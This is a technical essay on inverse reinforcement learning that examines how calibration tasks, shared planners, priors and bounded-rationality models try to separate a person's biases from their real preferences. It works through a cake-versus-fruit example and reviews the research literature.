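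| β | b | Inferred D for cake over fruit | Takes the token at hand in a second task with D = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 (prefers cake) | 73% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 (indifferent) | 82% |
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.25 (prefers fruit) | 92% |

All three rows fit both the 62 per cent and the 73 per cent of afternoons with cake. A second calibration task, with the more valuable token at hand, distinguishes them, because two tasks give two equations, which is enough to find both β and b.

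The answer is only as good as two assumptions: that the experimenter is right about the calibration reward, and that the pull is the same in both tasks. Let b₁ be the pull in the calibration task and b₂ the pull in the kitchen. Let e be the amount by which the person's true D in the calibration task exceeds the experimenter's figure. With β at 1,

inferred D − true D = (b₂ − b₁) − e

If the pull of real cake is 2, the person's true D is −1, and the inferred value of 0 is off by the amount the bias changed. If the pull is 0, the true D is 1, and the bias model has absorbed the person's real liking for cake.

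A mistaken calibration reward can also cause absorption. Suppose the person finds crossing the room tiresome, and the effort cancels out the far token's extra value. Then D in the calibration task was really 0, the pull is only 0.5, and the person prefers cake by half a unit. The experimenter has counted a reasonable dislike of effort as a bias, so the calibrated model attributes the choice of cake to bias rather than to a preference. In each of these cases the model still predicts the person's snacks perfectly.

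### Calibrating what a person believes

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, calibrated a model of people's mistaken beliefs about how the world works. They assume that people plan well, apart from Boltzmann noise, but base their plans on these mistaken beliefs. For example, people tend to underestimate inertia, so they may steer a heavy object past its target. The algorithm receives the rewards for a set of training tasks and looks for the rules of motion that would make the person's actions most likely if the person believed them.

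One training task is not enough here either, because if the person always heads for the same target, the algorithm can explain any action by supposing that the person expected it to lead straight there. Such a model is close to the indifferent planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, since it fits the behaviour without revealing anything about the person. Reddy and colleagues therefore used many targets and required one set of beliefs to explain the person's actions across all of them. They also tried restricting the beliefs so that the person could expect an action to have only results that some real action could produce.

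The first tests used simulated people on a grid of 49 squares, any of which could be the target. One person had the direction buttons mixed up in the same way everywhere, while another had them mixed up differently in different places. The learned beliefs became more accurate as the number of targets grew, and the consistent confusion was much easier to learn. Restricting the beliefs sometimes helped with the consistent confusion and had mixed effects with the one that varied by location.

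Reddy and colleagues also tested whether calibration improved the inferred reward. Ordinary IRL failed on the simulated people with mixed-up buttons, but it recovered accurate rewards once it was given the learned beliefs. An algorithm that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than calibration. Their method can in principle run without known rewards, but they found that this usually made the correct beliefs too hard to learn.

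They then recruited 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played five unassisted rounds at each of nine landing sites. The physics model that best explained their play ran slower than the real game, as if they underestimated gravity. An assistant used this model to work out where each player was trying to go, then chose the thruster that would take them there in the real game. Assisted players landed far more often and crashed far less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

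This is good evidence that calibration can find a useful model of a real person's mistakes. The assistant worked even when its model was fitted to earlier players, and a model fitted later to the player's own rounds came out the same. But the model differed from the real physics mainly in one number, the speed of the game, and calibration and assistance used the same game. The study with people also didn't test whether the model could recover an unknown reward. It doesn't show that the players held false beliefs either, since players who understood the physics but reacted too slowly might also appear to expect a slower game.

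### Calibrating how reliable a person is

Ghosal and colleagues calibrated only β. They asked people to pursue a few known rewards, found the β that made the responses most likely, and used it to infer a held-out reward. In simulations of people whose errors were purely random, calibrating on four known rewards with five responses each was enough to do about as well as knowing the true β.

Seven people then took part in a small study. For each of five rewards, they steered through a grid with slippery controls five times and chose between pairs of routes five times. The researchers inferred each reward with a β fitted to the other four. This worked better than assuming β was 1 when the researchers learned from the steering. It made little difference when they learned from the route choices, because people made few mistakes there.

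Their simulations of biased people help show when calibration carries over from one reward to another. For myopic people, the fitted β barely changed with the reward. For optimists, who overestimate the probability of good outcomes, β varied much more, and calibration did no better than assuming β was 1. A likely reason is that an optimist's distortion depends on which outcomes count as good, so it changes with the reward, while myopia reduces how far ahead a person looks by the same amount whatever they want.

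A stable β isn't enough, however. When the simulated people were extremely myopic, β stayed the same and the model fitted their behaviour closely, but many other rewards fitted it about equally well. An algorithm with the correct model of myopia still inferred the reward more accurately.

### Learning the reward directly

Reddy and colleagues fit a model of the person and then use it to infer the reward, as Algorithm 1 of Shah and colleagues does. Schwarzer and colleagues don't use a planner. Their method, Supervised Reward Inference, trains a neural network to predict rewards from behaviour, using examples where the reward is known.

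For each training task, the network receives some recordings of behaviour, τ, and a separate sample of states labelled with their rewards. One part of the network condenses the recordings into a list of numbers. Another part takes this list and a state s, and predicts the reward there, R̂(s, τ). Training minimises the average squared error:

E[(R̂(s, τ) − R(s))²]

The recordings only have to indicate what the goal is. They don't have to pass through the labelled states or show anyone achieving the goal.

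Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, given enough data, this method does as well as any method could with the same behaviour. The proof has three steps:

- The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible values. The predicted reward therefore approaches E[R(s) | τ], the average reward in state s over all the tasks that could have produced the behaviour, each weighted by its probability.
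- A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of the rewards along the way. The policy that is best for the average reward function therefore also earns the most on average across the possible reward functions.
- Small errors do limited damage. If every predicted reward is within δ of the correct average, acting on the predictions costs at most 2δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.95, the limit is 40δ.

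The theorem assumes that rewards vary continuously from state to state, that the network can represent the correct average, and that training finds the best possible fit. The labelled states must also cover every state the system might reach. The most demanding assumption is that the later tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, including how people turn rewards into behaviour. This is a stronger version of the assumption that the pull of a token equals the pull of cake. The theorem is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's result because the reward labels supply information that behaviour lacks.

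### The calibration set as a prior

"As well as any method could" does not mean that the method finds the true reward. Suppose that 80 per cent of the people in the training set really prefer cake (D = 1, b = 0), while the other 20 per cent prefer fruit but give in to nearby cake (D = −1, b = 2). All of them take cake on 73 per cent of afternoons. For a new person who does the same, the network returns

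0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

and a helper serves cake. If the proportions are the other way round, the network returns −0.6 and the helper serves fruit. The new person's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the people in the training set have decided the answer. In Bayesian terms, they act as the prior.

That is a sensible way to handle uncertainty if the new person resembles the people in the training set. Even then, with the first set of proportions, one person in five gets the wrong snack every day. The average also doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. With equal numbers of both kinds of people, the network returns 0, just as it would for somebody known to be indifferent. A helper that could ask a question would need to tell these cases apart, because the answer matters a great deal in the first and hardly at all in the second.

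### From grids to robot arms

In their comparison with Algorithm 1, Schwarzer and colleagues met the requirement that training and test tasks match. All the grids came from one random generator, and each simulated person kept the same bias. With 5,000 grids for training and another 2,000 to choose the best version of the network, their method recovered close to the maximum reward for all twelve simulated people.

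They suggest that it did well because it avoids approximating the planner and then searching backwards through that approximation for a reward. Their network may also have learned what rewards in these grids usually look like, for instance that only seven squares have one. Algorithm 1 doesn't use this information when it infers a reward. If that explains part of the network's advantage, the advantage would shrink in a world with different kinds of rewards.

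Their other tests used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Scripts produced all the behaviour. The network trained on 1,280 tasks, each with up to 100 recordings and 10,000 labelled states. A second algorithm then learned to act on the inferred rewards. A score of 1 means the arm or object is at the goal, and 0 means it is no closer than at the start.

In the most striking test, the task was to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the recordings only showed the arm reaching towards the goal. The system scored 0.822, compared with 0.903 for one trained on the true rewards. Three methods that assume the behaviour is worth copying scored zero or slightly less.

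In another test, the arm circled a point on the opposite side of the workspace from the goal. The error was large but consistent, so the network could learn to undo it. The results depended heavily on the amount of calibration data:

| Training tasks | Labelled states per task | Reaching a goal | Picking up and placing an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 1,280 | 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
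| 1,280 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 320 | 10,000 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 320 | 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 320 | 100 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| True rewards | – | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Eighty reaching tasks with 1,000 labels each gave a fairly good result. Pick-and-place tasks needed far more data, partly because their reward jumps when the object arrives, which violates the theorem's continuity assumption.

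Many of the failures came from rewards that the second algorithm could exploit. In regions the labelled states did not cover, the network sometimes predicted high rewards that did not exist, and the arm pursued them. The network also tended to model the large reward for success at the expense of the small rewards for grasping, so the arm often failed to pick up the object. Schwarzer and colleagues had to show the network more examples of grasping as training went on.

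In one variant of the method, the network predicted only the position of the goal, and a ready-made controller handled the movements. With just 80 training tasks, this variant scored 0.76 on picking up and placing. This suggests that the network could infer the goal from the recordings without much trouble, and that the difficulty lay in learning a whole reward function that was safe to optimise. The variant works only if the designer already knows that the goal is a position, and what people want can rarely be described that way.

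### Are the rewards in a game really known?

Schwarzer and colleagues could read the true rewards from the simulator. With human subjects, an experimenter has to announce a reward and hope that they adopt it. Ghosal and colleagues describe this as having to "incept" the reward into a person's head, and note that it has worked in driving simulators but may be difficult elsewhere.

In Lunar Lander, the announced reward can differ from the one players actually pursue. The reward that Reddy and colleagues used in calibration penalizes speed, tilting and moving away from the landing site. Players who want to land safely may not mind tilting on the way down. Players rated their enjoyment of the unassisted game at 3.92 out of 7, slightly below neutral. A bored player may care little about the score, and one who enjoys taking risks may come in fast on purpose. The algorithm would have to attribute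 either player's behavior to a mistaken belief about physics. The success of the assistance suggests that most players wanted to land, but it is much weaker evidence that they cared about the smaller penalties.

Paying people does not remove the problem, because they care about more than the payment. In one task from *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* (Pike, Board and colleagues, 2026), participants could accept or refuse short rounds of sorting digits into odd and even. Each round paid between one and four points, which the researchers later converted into money, and harder rounds required more switching between the two categories. Psychologists use this task because people differ in how much effort puts them off. An observer who treated the points as the whole reward would record a tired person's refusal of a hard, low-paying round as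 a mistake.

The bonus for the whole task averaged £1.28. With so little at stake, boredom or pride in a good score could easily matter as much as the money. An experimenter could measure some of these other motives by varying the effort and the payment separately. But each additional motive is another unknown that needs its own calibration tasks.

### Do biases carry over to other tasks?

Shah and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that people plan the same way across variations of one task, but they expected biases to differ between tasks because people rely on task-specific rules of thumb. Psychologists have tested this by giving the same people several tasks, fitting a model to each and comparing the results.

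Pike and colleagues gave five tasks to 548 people, and 115 of them repeated the tasks two weeks later. The fitted parameters were fairly stable between sessions, so they measured something real about how a person does a given task. But parameters that supposedly measured the same trait in different tasks were mostly unrelated. The exceptions were parameters similar to β, which describe how consistently people choose the option they value more.

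In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) found much the same in 291 people aged 8 to 30, who each completed three learning tasks. People who chose more randomly in one task tended to do so in the others, although the relationship was weaker than measurement error alone would explain. How fast people learned from good outcomes did not carry over between tasks. This learning rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.07 in one task, 0.22 in another and 0.77 in the third.

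Some of that variation is sensible adaptation rather than a change in bias. The highest learning rate came from a task in which the correct answer switched without warning, so it made sense to give recent outcomes more weight. But a system that calibrated a learning rate on one task and used it on another would be wrong in either case.

*Joint Cognitive Models Reveal Sources of Robust Individual Differences in Conflict Processing* supports the same division in tasks where people must ignore distracting information, such as naming the colour of a word that spells a different colour. It reports that general traits, such as how cautiously people respond, carried over between these tasks, while the mechanisms for dealing with the distraction were specific to each task.

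The evidence for transfer is therefore strongest for β, the parameter that Ghosal and colleagues calibrate. But β cannot correct a consistent error. The evidence is much weaker for parameters like the pull towards nearby cake.

Even β may depend on the setting. If one gamble is at least as likely as another to pay any given amount or more, and more likely for some amounts, then anyone who wants more money should choose it, whatever they think of risk. This makes the choice close to an ideal calibration task. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, found that participants in a large online study consistently chose too evenly between such gambles, which they attribute to extra random noise in that dataset. A β calibrated on these choices might greatly underestimate how carefully the same people choose a mortgage.

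Some studies are more encouraging. *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour* compared people's choices in a task about gains and a task about losses. A model in which each person had the same prior expectations in both tasks fitted better than one with separate expectations for each. But the model allowed a different level of randomness in each task and included a bias towards acting in only one of them, so a system that calibrated this bias in one task and applied it to the other would have been wrong.

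*Predicting human decision-making across task conditions via individuality transfer* (Higashi, 2026) used 81 people's choices in a two-step decision task to predict what the same people would do in a three-step version, and the reverse. A neural network made better predictions than a standard learning model with parameters fitted to each person. But the two versions were very similar, and the network had trained on other people's choices in both. It also predicted behaviour without inferring rewards, so its success does not show that it separated goals from biases.

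Research on gambling suggests that a model calibrated on one group of people may predict poorly for another, especially if the model is flexible. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict the sure amount of money that people would consider as good as a gamble. When the training and test data came from the same group, flexible machine-learning methods usually did slightly better than economic theories with a few parameters, but they were less reliable than those theories on new groups. The researchers divided each model's error on a new group by the lowest error that any of their models achieved when fitted directly to that group. For one flexible method, the middle 90 per cent of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 6.42. For prospect theory, which has a few parameters for how people distort probabilities and weigh losses,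 the range was 1.02 to 2.62.

The difference almost vanished when every group had faced the same gambles. The flexible methods had worked for new people but failed on new gambles. A flexible bias model calibrated on known rewards may therefore work well for a new person on a familiar task but badly on a new task, even for a familiar person. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes a similar advantage for economic models in recommending policies on cash payments to families in new settings, but cautions that more research is needed to establish how general the pattern is.

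Developers can test whether a calibration transfers by calibrating on one task with a known reward and then inferring the reward in another. They could find out roughly where the calibration stops working by making the second task less and less like the first. But every such test needs a known reward to compare with the inferred one, so developers can't test the calibration on tasks such as designing a city or running a company, where nobody can write down what the person wants.

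## Does sharing one planner across many tasks solve it?

A system can fit a single bias model to everything a person does, instead of a new one for each task. Shah and colleagues thought this especially attractive for an assistant that can watch someone for a while before helping. The method needs no known rewards, and a bias model that has to fit every task should have less room to explain away any particular goal.

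### Counting the unknowns

Suppose the person from the cake example makes three choices a day, each between something nearby and something a few steps away. They take cake over fruit 73 per cent of the time, tea over coffee 88 per cent and the newspaper over a novel 50 per cent. The log-odds of taking the nearby option are therefore 1, 2 and 0. In each task i, the log-odds equal the person's preference for the nearby option, Dᵢ, plus their bias toward whatever is near, bᵢ.

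If the pull can differ between tasks, three equations contain six unknowns. In general, n tasks give n equations and 2n unknowns, and every preference could be anything. If one pull b applies to all the tasks, only n + 1 unknowns remain. Some of the solutions are:

| Shared pull b | Cake over fruit | Tea over coffee | Newspaper over novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

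The gaps between the columns are the same in every row. The system can no longer assume a different bias for each task, such as treating the choice of tea as a real preference and the choice of cake as a weakness of exactly the right size. It can also infer that the preference for tea over coffee is one unit stronger than the preference for cake over fruit. But whether to serve cake or fruit still depends on b. Each additional task adds one equation and one unknown, so there will always be one more unknown than there are equations.

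Sharing rules out less when the planner is more flexible. As Shah and colleagues point out, it does not rule out a planner that reverses every reward, because that one planner can explain all the tasks if every inferred reward is reversed too. A shared planner could also recognise each task and return a stored answer whatever the reward, so they penalise complicated planners as well. Sharing achieved little by itself in their experiment, where one network served all 8,000 grids but the inferred rewards were useless unless the network started out near optimal.

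### A preference that is present everywhere

In practice a system will choose one of the solutions, and its prior assumptions determine which. Suppose it expects each preference to be drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the shared pull from one with mean 0 and variance 4. The person has no bias at all, but in every task they truly prefer the option at hand by 1. After a long record, the system knows that the log-odds are 1 in each task. Its best estimate of the pull is then

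estimated b = 4n / (4n + 1)

and it attributes only the remainder to preference:

| Tasks | Estimated pull (truly 0) | 95 per cent range for the pull | Estimated preference (truly 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.95 to 2.55 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.01 to 1.89 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.80 to 1.19 | 0.002 |

With each added task, the bias model absorbs more of the preference and the system becomes more confident in the error. The true pull of 0 is still well within the range after one task, but it is ten standard deviations away after a hundred.

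This happens because the prior penalizes each preference separately but the bias only once. A preference of 1 lowers the log-probability by ½ in every task, or 50 over a hundred tasks, while a shared pull of 1 lowers it by ⅛ in total. If the prior expects smaller biases, the same result just takes more tasks. With a prior variance of 0.25 instead of 4 for the pull, the estimated pull is 0.20 with one task, 0.50 with four and 0.96 with a hundred.

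The faulty assumption is that a person's preferences for nearby things average out to zero. As tasks accumulate, the estimated pull of nearby things approaches the true pull plus the person's average preference for those things. If an experimenter lays out the options at random, that average should be close to zero, and more tasks help. But people tend to keep things they like within reach at home, so the average there is probably positive, and more tasks won't remove the error.

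It would be more careful to use a prior that allows for a preference common to all the tasks. If that preference also has a variance of 4, the system ends up dividing the 1 equally between preference and pull, and it remains uncertain about the division however many tasks it sees. This is an improvement because the system at least represents that uncertainty.

Swapping the positions of the options would expose the coincidence, unless the person prefers nearness itself. Someone with a bad knee has good reason to take whatever is closest, and after a swap they would still choose the nearer option, just as a biased person would. A helper that mistook this preference for a bias would see no harm in moving things further away.

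### Reading the same pattern as a goal

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) makes the opposite assumption, that what a person's tasks have in common is part of the reward. It divides the reward in each task into a known part specific to the task, such as getting coffee or parking a car, and an unknown part that the person brings to every task, such as health, financial well-being, moral and legal principles, and courtesy to other drivers. It assumes that the person acts optimally for the sum of the two.

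They prove that a system free to choose the tasks can find the unknown part quickly. It varies the known reward, observes when the person's choice changes, and halves the remaining uncertainty each time. In the kitchen, the system would pay the person to take fruit and raise the payment until they take fruit and cake equally often. With a payment of m, the log-odds of cake are D + b − m, so this happens at a payment of 1 both for someone who prefers cake by 1 and feels no pull towards it, and for someone who prefers fruit by 1 but feels a pull of 2 towards nearby cake. The method would record a liking for cake in both cases.

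So if someone leans towards the nearby option by 1 in each of a hundred tasks, the first system attributes almost all of the lean to bias and the second all of it to values. Both fit the behaviour perfectly. The same choice between bias and values arises for any trait a person shows in every task, such as caution, thrift or a dislike of being hurried.

### Many environments, one known planner

The theorems on identifying a reward from more than one environment don't contradict the counting argument, because they assume that the reward is the same in every environment and that the planner is known.

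Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an experimenter who can design any environment. The experimenter first finds the person's best and worst states by offering choices between pairs, which halves the candidates each time. For each remaining state, the experimenter then offers a choice between that state and a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds until the person switches. Because many comparisons can run at once, about 20 experiments can place 100 states on a scale from 0 to 1 to within 0.01. By contrast, when Amin and Singh tried to infer rewards from a single simulated maze, even the best of many attempts typically misjudged at least one square by more than 5, when the largest reward was 10.

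The method assumes that the person judges the odds correctly. Suppose an optimist treats a 40 per cent chance of the best state as a 50 per cent chance. They will be indifferent between that gamble and a state worth 0.5, so the algorithm will record the state's value as 0.4. Further experiments would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study people whose choices follow a version of the Boltzmann formula. With ten states and five actions, there are 50 rewards to find, but a policy contains only 40 independent probabilities, so ten numbers remain free. A second environment with the same rewards supplies another 40 probabilities without adding any rewards to find. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments, or two people with different discount factors, determine the reward up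 to an added constant if the environments or discount factors differ enough.

In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) gave a test for what counts as enough, which a computer can run on the environments' transition probabilities. In a grid of 100 squares, changing the chance of a random move from 40 to 20 per cent was enough. They also found that no number of people or environments is enough when part of the situation, such as the weather, changes regardless of what anyone does. A person who loves sunshine and one who doesn't care about it make the same choices if neither can affect the weather. This ambiguity may do little harm, since in a simulated grid with wind, the reward inferred from four experts was still wrong but led to the right behaviour under a new wind pattern.

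When tasks share a planner but each has its own reward, every new task adds as many unknowns as equations. Observing the same reward in a new environment instead adds equations without adding unknown rewards.

These results hold only if the observer knows the person's discount factor and level of randomness, and correctly assumes that the person has no systematic bias. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that humans "do not follow this idealized mathematical model". When the assumed planner is wrong, either no reward fits both environments, which exposes the mistake, or a single wrong reward fits both perfectly.

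*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports both outcomes in simulations where several experts share a reward but each has an unknown discount factor. With three experts, a search over discount factors in steps of 0.01 found that only the true ones fitted the behaviour in three small worlds. With two experts in the simplest world, every pair of discount factors tested could fit the behaviour perfectly, each with its own reward, and about 40 per cent of those rewards did badly in new tasks. The result on planning horizons that Rawat and Rust report comes from this work, so it rests on a numerical search in small worlds and depends on having enough experts.

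A shared reward can therefore provide extra equations for estimating a planner, if the planner differs from a known form in only a few parameters. A neural network with thousands of weights could easily have more unknowns than those extra equations can determine.

### Tasks similar enough to share a bias

Like calibration, sharing a planner assumes that a person's biases carry over from one task to another. The studies by Pike, Eckstein and their colleagues give reason to doubt this unless the tasks are very similar.

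If a person's bias differs between tasks, a system that assumes it is the same will attribute the difference to their rewards. Suppose someone is indifferent between cake and fruit and between tea and coffee, but has a bias toward the nearer option of 2 for food and 0 for drink. If the cake and tea are nearer, a system that assumes a bias of 1 for both will infer that they prefer cake to fruit by 1 and coffee to tea by 1.

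A compromise is to let the pull vary somewhat between tasks around a common value, but the designer has to decide how much variation to allow, because behaviour doesn't reveal it. If the log-odds vary between tasks with a variance of 1.5, all of that variance could come from preferences, or 1 could come from preferences and 0.5 from the pull.

Restricting the shared planner to similar tasks creates a different problem, because tasks similar enough to trigger the same bias will often involve the same goals too. Someone who chooses between nearby and distant snacks in the kitchen, at work and on a train may well have the same bias in all three places, but they probably also like cake equally in all three. A shared bias model absorbs preferences most completely when the preferences, like the bias, are the same across tasks.

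### One goal shared by several people

The reverse arrangement is to watch several people do one task and assume they share its goal but use different strategies. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, model each person's reward as a shared task reward plus an individual strategy reward. A penalty keeps the strategy rewards small, so what people have in common tends to end up in the task reward. Chen and colleagues assume that everyone is close to optimal at the task.

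The researchers tested the method on simulated agents that balanced a pole in 20 different ways or moved a one-legged robot in two. The inferred task reward had a correlation of 0.998 with the true one for the pole and 0.943 for the robot, compared with 0.51 and 0.89 for a standard method that fitted one reward to all the behaviour. In another test, ten people guided a robot arm through three kinds of table-tennis stroke, and the robot learned to perform all three. The researchers had no true reward to compare with the inferred one in this test, but the inferred reward was higher for successful returns than for versions of the same strokes that they had altered to look like misses.

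These are good results for separating a goal from differences in style. Some of the simulated agents held the pole slightly to the left and others slightly to the right, so averaging their behavior helped identify the goal. Errors that differ from person to person can also cancel out when averaged.

Errors that everyone makes do not cancel. In the cake example, give each person j their own pull bⱼ and the same preference D. Penalising the squares of the pulls makes the inferred preference equal to the average log-odds, so

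inferred D − true D = average of the bⱼ

If everyone prefers fruit by 1 and the pulls towards nearby cake average 2, the system infers that everyone prefers cake by 1. Watching more people doesn't correct this. Similarly, if all the students in a class underestimate how long their work will take, the system would infer that they all want to finish late. Chen and colleagues suggest that their approach might eventually separate out people's mistakes as well, but they leave this to future work. It could only separate out mistakes that people don't share.

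Combining the two arrangements does not remove the ambiguity either. Suppose ten people each perform the same 20 tasks, everyone has the same preferences, and each person's pull is the same in every task. The observer then has 200 equations and 30 unknowns, which is enough to test whether these assumptions fit. But adding 1 to every preference and subtracting 1 from every pull changes none of the predictions.

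A single task with a known reward for one of the ten people would settle it. The known reward would fix that person's pull, which would fix all the preferences, and these would fix everyone else's pull. Sharing can therefore let one calibration task determine all the other estimates, but any mistake in the calibration carries over to them. If the experimenter sets the known preference for the nearby option half a unit too low, the inferred preferences in all 20 tasks will be half a unit too low.

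## Do structured priors and capacity limits solve it?

Calibration measures a bias, and sharing a planner lets one measurement apply to many tasks. When the bias can't be measured, a designer can assume in advance how large it is likely to be or what form it takes. The effect of such an assumption is clearest in the single cake task.

### How a prior divides the sum

The person's afternoons establish that D + b = 1. Suppose the designer describes the preference D and the pull b by independent normal distributions, both with mean 0 and with variances var_D and var_b. The best estimate of the pull is then

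estimated b = var_b / (var_b + var_D)

and the preference gets the remainder. The more uncertain of the two quantities takes the larger share, because the prior penalises it less for moving away from zero. If the designer also changes the mean of the prior for b, the answer can change sign:

| Prior for the preference D | Prior for the pull b | Estimated D | Estimated b | Probability that the person prefers cake |
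|---|---|---|---|---|
| mean 0, variance 1 | mean 0, variance 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 59% |
| mean 0, variance 1 | mean 0, variance 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 96% |
| mean 0, variance 1 | mean 2, variance 0.25 | −0.8 | 1.8 | 4% |

A longer record does not change this division. If the designers in the second and third rows watched the same person for ten years, one would still be 96 per cent confident of cake and the other 96 per cent confident of fruit.

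Nor can the designer get the variances by watching more people, because behaviour reveals only their sum, just as it does across tasks.

Other penalties divide the sum differently. Many machine-learning systems penalise the absolute size of each number, which tends to set some of them to exactly zero. If the penalty is 1 per unit of preference and 1.1 per unit of pull, the explanation with the lowest total penalty is D = 1 and b = 0. If the two penalties are swapped, it is D = 0 and b = 1, so a difference of 0.1 determines whether the model infers that the person likes cake at all.

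### A cap on the bias

A hard limit on the pull is cruder than a normal distribution but easier to reason about. If the pull can't exceed 0.5 in either direction, D lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so the person prefers cake. If the limit is 1.5, D lies between −0.5 and 2.5, so it could have either sign. In general, the sign is known whenever the log-odds are larger in absolute value than the limit.

A cap can also be expressed as a choice frequency, which a non-specialist can judge. A pull of 0.5 would make an indifferent person take the nearer snack 62 per cent of the time, and a pull of 1.5 would make it 82 per cent. A designer who sets the cap at 0.5 is therefore claiming that nearness alone never raises this figure above 62 per cent.

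Even the looser cap is somewhat useful to a helper that has to choose between cake and fruit. Serving cake would lose at most 0.5 units an afternoon, if D is −0.5, while serving fruit could lose 2.5.

A cap that is too tight can make the system certain of the wrong preference. Someone who prefers fruit by 1 and feels a pull of 2 toward cake also has log-odds of 1 for cake, and with the cap at 0.5 the system becomes certain that this person prefers cake. Observing more afternoons can't contradict that conclusion, because some permitted D fits any percentage of cake choices. Swapping the plates could contradict it if the pull is equally strong in both positions. The log-odds would then change by twice the pull, which is 4 for this person, while the cap permits a change of at most 1.

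### A bias that goes away

Structure means an assumption about when a bias operates, not about its size. Suppose the pull of nearby food vanishes when neither snack is available yet. The helper asks the person each day to order tomorrow's snack, and they order cake 27 per cent of the time. The log-odds of cake are −1, and because the pull is absent, D = −1. The ordinary afternoons then imply a pull of b = 2, so the person prefers fruit but gives in to cake when it is nearby.

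This is a much better position than the prior offered, because the conclusion comes from the data. It still rests on an exclusion restriction, of the kind economists use, that the wish for cake does not depend on timing. People who order tomorrow's snack straight after lunch may not want cake then, but may really want it by four o'clock. In that case D is −1 when they order and 1 in the afternoon, there is no bias, and the model has absorbed a real appetite as if it were bias.

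The assumption that the pull vanishes completely matters less here. If half of it survives the delay, the two equations are D + b = 1 and D + b/2 = −1, which give b = 4 and D = −3. The size of the preference is quite different, but its direction is the same.

### Naming the biases in advance

Evans and colleagues built this kind of structure into a full planner. Their simulated people differ in how much they value each restaurant, which ones they believe are open, how steeply they discount the future and how random their choices are. Each person also either has no discounting bias, is a naive discounter who doesn't foresee temptation, or is a sophisticated discounter who does. Every quantity has a uniform prior between fixed limits, so the model combines named biases with caps. The program then computes the probability of each combination on a grid, given the route the person took.

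In one of their examples, Alice sets out along the shortest path to the vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If she isn't acting at random, she is probably a naive discounter. In that case she must value the café more than the doughnuts, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not so much more that she could resist them. Her preference can be inferred from the start of the route, as it can from the order placed a day ahead, because both rewards are still some way off.

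Beth takes a long detour to the same café, as a sophisticated discounter would to avoid the doughnuts. But her detour also passes near a closed noodle shop. If her beliefs are unknown, the detour could also mean that she wanted noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the café. The system's estimate of how much she likes noodles then depends on the prior probability that she thought the shop was open.

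Evans and colleagues compared the model's conclusions with those of human judges. When 71 people wrote their own explanations of the two routes, their top three kinds of explanation matched the model's. False beliefs and ordinary preferences ranked above temptation in both cases, because temptation explains the routes only if the values fall in a narrow range. In the case with two visits to the doughnut shop and one to the café, 54 per cent of 50 judges thought the person preferred the café, and the model's probability was 0.59. The margin of error was 7 points, so the judges may have been evenly split.

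This shows that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's, not that they are correct. Evans and colleagues say that the field needs a better standard than human judgement. The 0.59 also depends on the prior, and it rises if the designer assumes high levels of random noise are less likely. Some judges suggested that the person wanted variety, an explanation the model doesn't include.

### Limits on how far people plan

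A bias model can also have very little capacity because it describes a single limitation. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) assume that people plan correctly but stop early. The planner's only unknown is the budget, which is the number of search steps a person takes before acting.

They illustrate the idea with a maze containing two stars. The agent goes to the orange star when both are easy to find, but to the blue one when the route to the orange star is harder to work out, even though its length hasn't changed. The Boltzmann model can't explain the switch, since the value of each route is the same as before, but a limited planning budget can. The limit can again be distinguished from the preference because the change affects only one of them. This approach would fail for someone who dislikes puzzles and would rather take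 the blue star than work out the route to the orange one, because the model would record that dislike as an inability.

In simulated mazes with five exits, the agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The method recovered these budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44 per cent of the agents' moves, compared with 20 per cent for a Boltzmann model. Jacob and colleagues conclude that the remaining errors came entirely from the inferred rewards. That may overstate the problem with the rewards, because the agents chose partly at random, so even a perfect model would have missed some moves. If the conclusion is right, a system can learn a person's limitation almost exactly and still be wrong about their goals.

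The conditions were also ideal, because the agents planned with exactly the procedure the method assumed. Jacob and colleagues then studied real people describing colours to a partner or playing chess, and the inferred budgets rose and fell with the players' skill and the difficulty of the task. But the rules of those games already determine what the players want, so the results don't show whether the method can separate an unknown goal from a limited budget.

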